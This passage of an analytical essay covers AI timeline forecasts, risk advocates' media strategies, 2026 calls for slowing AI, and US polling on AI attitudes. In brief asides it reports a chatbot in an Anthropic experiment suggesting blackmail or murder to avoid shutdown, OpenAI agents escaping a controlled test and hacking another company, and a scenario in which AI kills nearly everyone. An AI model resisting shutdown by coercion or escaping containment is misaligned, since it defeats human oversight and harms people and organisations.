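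AI laboratories' forecasts were sometimes even earlier. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction that could be proved wrong.

### What organisations did with less time

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, which had advised people on several ways to do good with their careers, decided to concentrate its new work on AGI while leaving its older advice online. The announcement, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2025), called it plausible that leading companies would develop AGI by 2030. A version dated April, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025), gives the timeframe as "within the next decade" instead. The charity evidently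 thought the strategy was right for either timeframe.

Some supporters were uneasy. People had often discovered the charity's wider community through global health or animal welfare, and one reader wondered whether newcomers would find AI too speculative. The reader also asked what would happen to the charity's reputation if AI levelled off at something impressive but ordinary. A commenter writing as untanglerfish proposed that the charity commit in advance to reversing the change if, for instance, investment in AI fell below a stated amount or models had not met a named benchmark by 2030. This would make the strategy easier to trust, because outsiders could tell when it had failed.

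In the same period, 80,000 Hours started its video programme. It also spent less on advertising and YouTube sponsorships after an internal review of their results.

MIRI carried out its plan for a short popular book in September 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states a condition but no year, so the passing of 2027 or 2035 cannot refute it. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praised the scenario but called the race ending its only realistic path and described the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles". The 80,000 Hours video team later felt that it had been "circling around" its central message (Messinger and Floyd, *New Video*, 2026), and in March 2026 it released a video about the book.

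The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence also avoided a deadline. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. People can sign it whether they expect superintelligence in three years or thirty.

Risk advocates also began paying people who already had an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes this as a change of strategy for a movement whose donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions. ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. A video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute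 had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. By comparison, the industry group Build American AI had about $50 million in cash.

Another programme, the Frame Fellowship, supported experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society. Videos about jobs met this condition, and at least one creator mostly made those. This suited the public's priorities, since the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned about AI, had found that people ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, according to the Inquirer.

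Sponsored creators did not always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, but wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions. His doubts may make him more credible to viewers who share them, but a group that wants a ban can't rely on him to call for one.

Choosing what will attract viewers can also distort the message. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail may have been accurate, but a viewer who saw only the new title would have had a much more frightening idea of the same experiment.

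The Inquirer adds that most experts see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to humanity. This is compatible with the high estimates of extinction risk in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, because the survey didn't ask whether the danger was imminent. Creators who turn such figures into videos have to distinguish how likely extinction is from how soon it might happen, which is harder when a scenario includes dates.

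### Calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 the group behind AI 2027 published its recommendations as another dated scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wanted all the major powers to agree to a deal that included a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Larsen said that development would then take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". This would give governments more time to deal with job losses and the concentration of power, and researchers more time to learn how to control the systems.

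The authors gave their plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's notes to a podcast about it. Kokotajlo thought that even if it happened, there was roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. By these figures, the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe is between 4% and 17%. The authors argued that every alternative they knew of was worse.

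They followed it in August with "How to pace the US frontier", a set of proposals for American regulation. Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to AI Futures Project.

By then people inside the laboratories were also asking for restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay that September in favour of pacing frontier AI development.

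Most of these people were asking governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose a slowdown on everyone. This is consistent if each company believes that stopping alone would only give a competitor the lead. It also lets a company keep building while it waits, which Coxon objected to. He gave up his job over this, which is harder to dismiss as marketing than signing a statement.

Opponents said the campaign itself was the problem. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Donald Trump accused risk advocates of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Chris Lehane of OpenAI linked "doomer" rhetoric to the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home. An account in the suspect's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book.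 One man's alleged crime is little evidence about whether the book is right, but campaigners who tell a mass audience that everyone will soon die have to expect that audience to include a few disturbed people.

Some more moderate critics took superintelligence seriously but thought early regulation would lock in the wrong rules, and did not trust the American government to write good ones. Others feared that alarm without a concrete proposal would encourage an AI race, as they thought earlier warnings had when OpenAI was founded. Merve Hickok, whose organisation promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money from both camps had polarised the field and drawn attention away from civil rights.

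The advocates did gain unusual allies. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders, who agree on very little, endorsed a declaration that called for "Keeping Humans In Charge". People can support that phrase without taking a view on whether or when extinction might happen.

### Arguing with dates or without them

The case for using dates is that politicians respond to urgency. One advocate who regularly meets ministers and officials observed that nobody prioritizes a problem they expect after they have left office. A senator with four years left in a term can reasonably ignore a danger in 2050, but not one in 2028. Supporters of forecasting add that most decision-makers do not already share the movement's assumptions, and that careful forecasts have persuaded some of them to look at AI when they might have looked at many other issues instead. A specific story may also counter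 the vague feeling that whatever happens is inevitable.

A leader of PauseAI's American branch thought this attention to dates was mostly wasted. She argued that the danger had been high and close enough to act on for at least two years, and that a good plan should work on a wide range of timelines. A pause on larger models is such a plan, because the case for it is the same whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2033. She thought forecasts frightened newcomers without telling them what to do, and gave sceptics a number to quibble with. She had also seen people abandon projects that would do the most good around 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, as though only work finished before the median forecast date would count.

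This last mistake is common. If the median is 2029, there is a 50% chance that AI arrives later, so a project that matures in 2030 keeps roughly half its value. A quicker project is worth switching to only if it is at least half as good. Her opponents in the discussion agreed that people plan too much around medians, but concluded that people should use the whole range of probabilities and keep trying to narrow it.

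The revisions of April 2026 give her argument some support. In the earlier example, a press campaign became a better choice than a five-year training programme once the chance of AI arriving within five years exceeded 30%. Suppose an advocate faced that choice in April 2026 and counted the automated coder as AI's arrival. On Kokotajlo's forecasts, the chance of arrival by April 2031 was above 50% both before and after the revision. On Lifland's, it rose from somewhat under 50% to somewhat over, but it was probably above 30% all along, so neither revision would have changed the decision.

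The disagreement between forecasters would have changed the choice. The median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, well below the threshold, so an advocate who believed the panel would choose the training programme. It is therefore much more useful to argue about whether AGI is likely within five years or thirty than to follow each eighteen-month shift in a forecast.

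A third position is that transformative AI will have no single arrival date. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay from April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. After models improve, companies still have to build useful products from them, workers have to learn to use the products, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they redesigned their factories, which took decades. People adopt new systems even more slowly in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous.

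If this is right, a campaign built around 2027 misdirects people even if a company builds an astonishing model that year, because the important changes will come gradually and society can correct mistakes along the way. But the scenario from Kokotajlo's group needs hardly any outside adoption at first, because AI speeds up AI research inside one company and reaches hospitals and factories much later. The dispute depends mainly on how far research can speed up without slow experiments in the real world. The scenario allows for part of the objection. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking about 50 times as fast as people, yet overall algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster because experiments still need computing power.

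### The cost of a missed date

Suppose two forecasters start out equally credible, in the sense that an observer gives each a 50% chance of having the better method. The first gives a 30% chance that transformative AI will arrive by a certain year, and the second gives 5%. The year passes and nothing has arrived. The first had given this outcome 70% and the second 95%. The observer should therefore multiply each forecaster's starting credibility by the probability they gave to what happened, and divide by the total:

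0.5 × 0.70 ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42

The first forecaster falls from 50% to about 42%. The loss is small because someone who gives a 30% chance of AI arriving expects that it probably won't. If AI had arrived, the same calculation would have raised the first forecaster to about 86%, but by then it might be too late for an advocate of caution to use that reputation.

If the two disagree by the same amount about three successive periods, and nothing arrives in any of them, the first forecaster drops further, to about 29%.

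The public may be much less forgiving, because people remember "2027" and few remember the probability attached to it. If an audience believes that the first forecaster was 90% sure, the same calculation takes his credibility from 50% to under 10%. Kokotajlo's group published its medians and its uncertainty, but far more people saw the year in the title, the headline and the video than read the supplements. Opponents with money for advertising also have a strong incentive to remind voters of a failed prediction without mentioning its probability.

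A missed date is evidence against an early arrival and has almost no bearing on whether the machines would be safe when they came, but a listener who feels misled about the date is likely to doubt the safety warnings too. A researcher warned in 2023 that early alarm could discredit later alarm in this way. AI 2027 depicts the same danger. In its race ending, safety advocates are "the butt of jokes" by 2028, after a series of disasters they predicted has failed to occur, and two years later the AI kills nearly everyone.

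Revising a forecast in public limits the damage among people who follow the revisions. Someone who knew that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to late 2029 would not count it heavily against him if 2027 passed quietly. But a viewer who saw the video once in 2025 has probably never heard of the revision, and one who hears that the date moved later and then earlier may conclude that the forecasters are making it up.

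## What polls show about changes in opinion, 2015–2026

By late 2026, Americans had been hearing prominent warnings about advanced AI for more than three years. The safest way to tell whether their opinions changed is to compare answers to the same pollster's identically worded question over time, because different wording can shift the result as much as a year of news.

### One large rise, then three flat years

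Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% by early August 2023. It was 51% and 50% in the next two surveys and 52% in June 2026. The share who were more excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in 2023 and 9% in 2026.

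The latest wave had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The margin for a change between two polls is larger because both polls have sampling error. If each has a margin of 1.8 points, the margin for the change is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. The 14-point rise between December 2022 and August 2023 far exceeds that margin, but every change since then falls within it. The 2021 question described AI at greater length, so the identically worded series begins in 2022.

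ChatGPT came out about two weeks before the December 2022 poll. GPT-4, the pause letter and the statement on extinction all followed in the next eight months, so Pew's figures can't separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of the warnings. The series also begins too late to show whether the public noticed *Superintelligence* or the open letter of 2015.

The techno-optimist manifesto, AI 2027 and the industry's political advertising all came after August 2023, and the national figure for concern about AI hardly changed after that date. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years, but among adults under 30 it kept rising and reached 55%, the first majority in that age group. Small declines among older people probably offset some of this rise, since the national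 figure stayed flat.

Opinion changed less steadily in Gallup's survey with Bentley University. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. An eight-point change would exceed sampling error even with only 500 respondents a year. A journalist could therefore accurately report either a sharp turn against AI since 2025 or no real change since 2023.

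Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a sample of 1,397 adults and a margin of error of 3.3 points, so a change of more than about 4.7 points is probably real. But if Gallup is right that attitudes were unusually mild in 2025, Quinnipiac first asked the question when concern was unusually low, and the 11-point rise overstates how far opinion has moved since 2023. The share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points, while the undecided share fell by seven, from 18% to 11%, so much of the change may have come from people making up their minds.

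Worry about AI has risen more modestly. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63% of 1,001 registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. In June 2026, 73% of 4,531 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they were worried about AI's increased use, up from 68% in 2023 (CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*). Both increases are probably larger than sampling error.

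Polls show little sign of a further shift in opinion during 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, asked about 1,300 people in February and March, and about as many in June and July, what effect AI would have on the United States over ten years. The share expecting a negative effect went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. In March, Reuters and Ipsos began asking whether AI is having a positive or negative effect on society. The negative share rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, its highest so far, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and a three-point rise between samples of that size could easily be chance.

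Expectations about jobs moved more consistently. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71% in Pew's polls between 2024 and 2026, from 73% to 79% in Gallup's between 2025 and 2026, and from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's between April 2025 and March 2026. Quinnipiac also found that the share of employed people very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete rose from 24% in 2023 to 30% in March 2026.

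### How much depends on the middle answer

In October 2026, a poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post* found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A month earlier, 39% had told Reuters and Ipsos that its effect was negative. Results for 2026 depend heavily on whether people can choose a middle option, so the difference between these polls does not show that opinion worsened sharply in a month.

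| Poll in 2026 | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March | Harm or good in daily life | 55% | 34% | Not offered |
| Pew Research Center, June | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Effect on the country over ten years | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Gallup | Harm or good in general | 39% | 9% | 52% |

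Reuters reported that the half of its September sample who chose neither "positive" nor "negative" were unsure or did not answer. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) gives similar figures, 35% negative and 10% positive, but reports that a majority of Americans think the effect is mixed. Ipsos' description seems more plausible, since so many people choose the middle answer when Gallup offers it.

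Opinion also depends on which use of AI people have in mind. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 45.4% agreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. In Annenberg's first survey of 2026, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country overall, but 57% expected a positive effect on medical research, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Amodei's emphasis on curing disease was evidently well chosen, although people can welcome new medicines and still think AI will do more harm than good.

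People also view AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In the ABC poll, 50% said it was good for them personally, while 42% said it was good for society. This may be why more people are using AI even as opinion of it worsens. The share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% between Quinnipiac's two polls.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Three polls in September asked whether AI development should slow down or was moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results of one by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast.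 Eight percent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right.

CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people worried that AI would harm people on its own, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Very few wanted to stop development completely, and people generally preferred to slow it down. Risk advocates can't count these people as supporters of a permanent ban, but could more plausibly count them as supporters of a verified slowdown.

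In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad one. The rest were unsure or did not answer. Asked about safety more generally, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

People did not trust politicians much either. AP-NORC found that 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. So majority support for slowing down AI does not give either party an obvious advantage.

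Fear of extinction is widespread but less common than more familiar fears. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 73% for AI hacking into secure computer systems. Reuters and Ipsos asked a different question in May 2023, and 61% said AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023)). Someone who puts that risk at 5% could say yes in 2023 and decline to call the risk high in 2026 without having changed their mind, so the two figures don't show that the fear has halved.

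### Slower, but ahead of China

Most people in the CBS poll also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. This is compatible with wanting to slow down, since a country that leads by a year can lose six months and still be ahead. Someone may also want China to slow down, as advocates of an international agreement propose.

When polls make people choose between developing AI carefully and staying ahead of other countries, large majorities choose caution. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 80% preferred a careful approach and 20% preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

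The wording favors caution, as it did in 2023, even without mentioning China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, and only 23% wanted rapid advance. The Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests how much appealing wording adds to support for caution. In that poll, 73% put safety first but only 55% called a slowdown good, so at least 18% of the sample wanted safety without endorsing a slowdown. Some of them probably hoped for better safety at the present speed.

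In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The industry's advertisements about beating China therefore appeal to something many people want, though fewer than want AI kept under human control.

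### Polls that advocates pay for

Risk advocates had tested the argument about China three years earlier. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans and shared it with Vox. The institute gave respondents five versions of the argument for building powerful AI before China does, and most rejected each one. On one question, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models could become even at the risk of American companies falling behind, and 14% disagreed. On another, 63% said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

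A sponsor can choose the questions, their order and which results to publish, so such figures deserve some suspicion. The question about restricting models at least included a drawback, which makes it a fairer test than asking whether AI should be safe. Later polls by Reuters and Fox News, which had no stake in the outcome, also found large majorities for caution over speed. They make the direction of the 2023 result credible, but they can't confirm the 63% because they had no question about preventing superintelligence. Many respondents may also have been reacting to an alarming word.

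Groups that promote AI have published more optimistic poll results. The poll of registered voters that Leading the Future and its nonprofit publicised in May 2026 found more optimists than pessimists, whereas the Annenberg surveys before and after it found more than twice as many pessimists as optimists. Registered voters differ somewhat from all adults, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Google also commissioned a poll, for which Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries in autumn 2025. A commissioned poll can be sound, but one whose result supports its sponsor's position needs checking against polls by organisations that would have published either result.

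### Few people put AI first

These attitudes have not made AI a leading political priority. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* groups people's own answers into categories, none of which is specific to AI. The closest category, "advancement of computers/technology", never exceeded 1% between April and September 2026, whereas AI 2027 imagined 20%.

AI ranks higher on other measures. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports a ranking of 39 issues in which AI came only 29th but had risen more than any other over the year, passing guns, climate change and abortion. Such a ranking reminds people that AI is an issue, whereas Gallup asks them to name problems themselves. AI can become more important to many people without becoming the first problem they think of.

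At the midterm elections in November, data centres had clearly become an election issue. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, cite an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called them "crucial" to their congressional vote and another 33% called them a major factor. Such figures can run high because voters can name any number of major factors. In the CBS News exit poll, roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

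Concern about data centres is also only partly about AI. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults about having one built in their community, and 65% opposed it. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Just 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its makers. The researchers found that opponents were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after accounting for party and ideology. This fits their view that the issue won votes, although some voters may have adopted their preferred candidate's position.

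### How soon the public expects it

Answers to the repeated poll questions seldom show when people expect transformative AI. Quinnipiac came closest in March 2026, when 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected (Newsmax, *Quinnipiac Poll*, 2026), but people can be surprised by the speed of progress without having a date in mind for human-level AI.

Two survey questions about jobs suggest that many people do not have a particular timeline in mind for AI's effects. Gallup asks whether AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, and Pew asks about the next twenty. More people should expect losses over the longer period, yet Gallup's figure was 79% and Pew's was 71%. Pew's answer choices may explain the reversal, because 14% of its respondents chose "not sure". Excluding them raises Pew's figure to about 83%, which is still only slightly higher than Gallup's. The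 small difference is consistent with people expecting job losses without considering how soon they will happen.

The 2025 Swedish survey did ask about dates. Many respondents put human-level AI more than twenty years away, which is closer to the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts than to Kokotajlo's, although the experts were judging a stricter definition. A campaign that depends on human-level AI arriving before 2030 has to convince such people of that timeline as well as the danger.

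### Countries with a more favourable view

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Ipsos found them more pessimistic than people in most of the 32 countries it surveyed about AI's effects on jobs and online disinformation. Nearly half of the Swedes surveyed in 2025 were mainly optimistic about AI, while only 18% of Americans in Annenberg's summer poll expected it to affect their country positively.

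Southeast Asia appears more favourable still. In the international polling collected in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Singapore (81%) and Indonesia (76%) had the highest figures on one measure, against a global average of 54%. Favourable answers about AI may partly reflect confidence in whoever is meant to control it, and this confidence varies widely. Across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

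Promoters could cite the comparison as evidence that hostility to AI is not inevitable. Risk advocates could reply that Singaporeans may be more relaxed because they expect their government to regulate AI, in which case other countries would need similar rules to produce similar attitudes. Differences in translation and in how people tend to answer surveys may also explain part of the gap.

### What moved opinion in 2026

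In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Some advocates had expected this kind of visible failure to alarm the public. But the break-in cannot have caused the 11-point rise that Quinnipiac recorded in March, or the result of an Economist/YouGov poll in May, in which 71% said AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026)). It may help explain why hacking topped the list of feared risks in October, but there is no way to tell without an earlier poll that asked the same question.

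The companies called for a slowdown even later. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had followed that news, but the share with a negative view had risen only three points since August. The warnings may have changed what people wanted done more than how they felt about AI, but Reuters had no earlier figure to compare with the 55% who supported a slowdown.

Fear of job losses fits the timing better, because it rose in all three poll series that measured it. The largest changes in Gallup's survey were among people aged 18 to 29, many of whom are looking for a first job. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of this group expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. CBS News also found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways.

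This is the most plausible single explanation, but cause and effect could be reversed. Someone who comes to dislike AI because it fills the internet with rubbish may more readily believe that it will also destroy jobs. People can also fear losing work when few jobs have actually been lost. Companies announced a wave of AI-related job cuts in the spring, including 17% of the staff at the software firm Intuit, while the American economy was still adding jobs strongly.

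The idea that data centres worsened attitudes to AI fits some of the evidence. Quinnipiac found 65% opposed to one in their community in March, so the issue was already unpopular when attitudes to AI worsened. In Annenberg's polling, opposition to local data centres rose sharply by August, but expectations of AI's effect on the country did not worsen between its two surveys. If anger about construction had been driving general attitudes during those months, those expectations should have worsened too. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good also opposed local data centres, which could mean that either view led to the other.

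Campaigns by risk advocates are harder to rule out. The 80,000 Hours video and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares both appeared between Quinnipiac's two polls. But the rise of eleven percentage points represents roughly 29 million of about 265 million American adults. Even if each of the video's 8.9 million views by December 2025 had come from a different American who changed their mind, the video would account for less than a third of the rise. A campaign could have had a larger indirect effect through journalists and politicians, which view counts don't measure.

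The industry's advertising was running too, and attitudes did not improve. It may still have prevented a larger decline.

Timing can rule out a cause that came too late, as with the break-in and the March poll, but when several causes were present together, it can't show how much each contributed. Quinnipiac's polls were eleven months apart, and in between Americans heard about layoffs, data centres, new models and warnings from company heads. These also reinforced one another. Amodei's prediction early in 2026 that AI would cause an "unusually painful" disruption of the job market, for example, was both a company warning and a reason to worry about jobs.

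Pollsters could learn more about why opinions change by repeatedly interviewing the same people in places that differ in one respect, such as towns where a company has just announced a data centre and similar towns without one. If attitudes to AI worsened only in the first group, the planned data centre would be a much more likely cause than national news, which reached both groups.

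## Why public opinion on such matters changes slowly

In Pew's polls, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose 14 points in eight months and then hardly changed for three years. Long flat stretches are normal in public opinion, and political scientists have argued about their causes for decades. Some think most adults hold settled views that are hard to change, while others think most people have no settled view on most subjects. Either could produce the same flat poll results.

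### Steady totals, unsteady answers

In *What Moves Public Opinion?* (1987), Page, Shapiro and Dempsey compared 80 pairs of American polls in which a pollster had repeated a question word for word, on average about three months later. Support for a policy in the first poll accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the second. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because it largely reflects differences between policies. A policy with 80% support in March rarely has 20% in June. The average change was about five points, and in nearly half of the pairs the change was too large to be sampling error.

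The three political scientists reasoned that most people have little to gain from studying policy. New information should change someone's preference only if it reaches them, they understand it, it bears on the policy, they believe the source, and it differs from what they already thought. Much of the news about AI after 2023 probably did not meet the last condition, since someone who had already heard Geoffrey Hinton warn that AI might kill everyone learned little from hearing another scientist repeat the warning.

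Individuals' answers change much more than the totals do. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) compares interviews with the same Americans in January and June 1980. On relations with Russia and on government services, only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman concluded that most people have *considerations*, often conflicting reasons for favouring one side or the other, rather than a finished opinion on each issue. They answer survey questions using whichever considerations are on their minds at the time.

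Poll results can stay steady even when individuals often change their answers. Suppose, as a simplification, that everyone has ten considerations about AI, six worrying and four hopeful, and answers a two-way question by picking one at random. About 60% of any large sample will express worry, this year and next, but a given person has only a 52% chance of giving the same answer both years (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Zaller and Feldman observed a similar rate of consistency, although their questions allowed more than two answers.

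If people hold mixed considerations and answer polls from whichever come to mind, a campaigner can persuade thousands of them for an afternoon without affecting the next poll. To change the poll result, he has to give many people lasting considerations or make one kind come to mind more often. A prompt can do the latter very effectively. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of respondents would allow communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% among those first asked about American reporters in Russia. Mixed considerations may also explain why so many people choose the middle answer about AI when a pollster offers one.

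*The Rational Public*, by Page and Shapiro, accepts that individuals' opinions fluctuate but finds collective opinion coherent and responsive to new events and arguments. Both can be true, because random changes cancel out in a large sample while changes in the same direction add up. A steady majority for slowing AI down may therefore consist of different people in each poll, and its steadiness does not show that people would keep that view if opponents started advertising against it.

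### Experts, commentators and parties

To find out what changed opinion, Page and colleagues examined television news from before and between the polls in each pair. A single story in which an expert or a study probably favoured a policy was associated with a rise in support of about three points. A favourable remark by a commentator was associated with a rise of more than four, though the team suspected that these remarks partly reflected a wider consensus among journalists or political leaders. A statement by the president was associated with a rise of about a third of a point, or none if the president was unpopular. The individual estimates are fragile because the team fitted 20 measures of news content to only 80 cases.

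Events had no clear effect of their own, and the team presumed that they influenced opinion mainly through what other people said about them. This may be especially true of AI. Anyone can see that a bridge has collapsed, but when AI agents escape a controlled test and break into another company's computers, most people need someone they trust to explain how serious it is.

Interest groups tended to push public opinion away from the positions they advocated. Opinion clearly moved this way in more than 20 cases, although some groups may have spoken up only because they were already losing. Advertising about AI by companies and campaigners might also backfire, but only among viewers who know who paid for it, and the audiences of paid influencers could not always tell.

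Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, reconsidered a theory he had published twenty years earlier. In that theory, people receive messages from politicians and other prominent figures, accept those from figures they trust, and draw on what they have accepted when they answer polls. Opinion therefore stays stable while leaders repeat the same positions and shifts when they change them. Zaller still believed in the mechanism but thought he had exaggerated its importance. Newer research had found that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight when they vote.

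He also thought that politicians often follow *latent opinion*, views that may not show up in polls but are likely to emerge later. In 1963 John F. Kennedy believed that voters would remove him if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls showed no deep public commitment to defending South Vietnam, but Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right.

Americans do not yet have a clear party line to follow on AI. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders endorsed the same declaration, and 39% of Americans trust neither party on the issue. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues write in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that opinion change is generally poorly understood on issues that do not divide the parties. If the parties took opposite sides on AI, their supporters would probably follow. National opinion might still barely change, because a shift among one party's supporters could offset the opposite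 shift among the other's.

### Change by replacement

Opinion can also change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people become adults. Suppose 1.75% of adults leave the population each year and the same number of new adults replace them. In a town of 10,000 adults, that is 175 people. If 40% of those leaving favour a policy and 60% of those arriving do, the town loses 70 supporters and gains 105. The net gain of 35 raises support by 0.35 percentage points. At that pace, a ten-point rise takes more than 28 years.

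Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, estimated how much of the change in American attitudes to women's roles between 1972 and 1988 came from younger generations replacing older ones and how much from people changing their minds. Both contributed substantially, but generational replacement moved opinion steadily away from traditional attitudes, while the effect of people changing their minds varied erratically from survey to survey.

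In *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, Davis compared generational replacement to climate and changes of mind to weather. Across 42 questions about politics, race, religion, crime, sex and free speech, he found an average shift towards liberal answers of about two points a decade. The average understates how much opinion moved on particular questions, because conservative shifts on crime partly cancelled liberal shifts on race.

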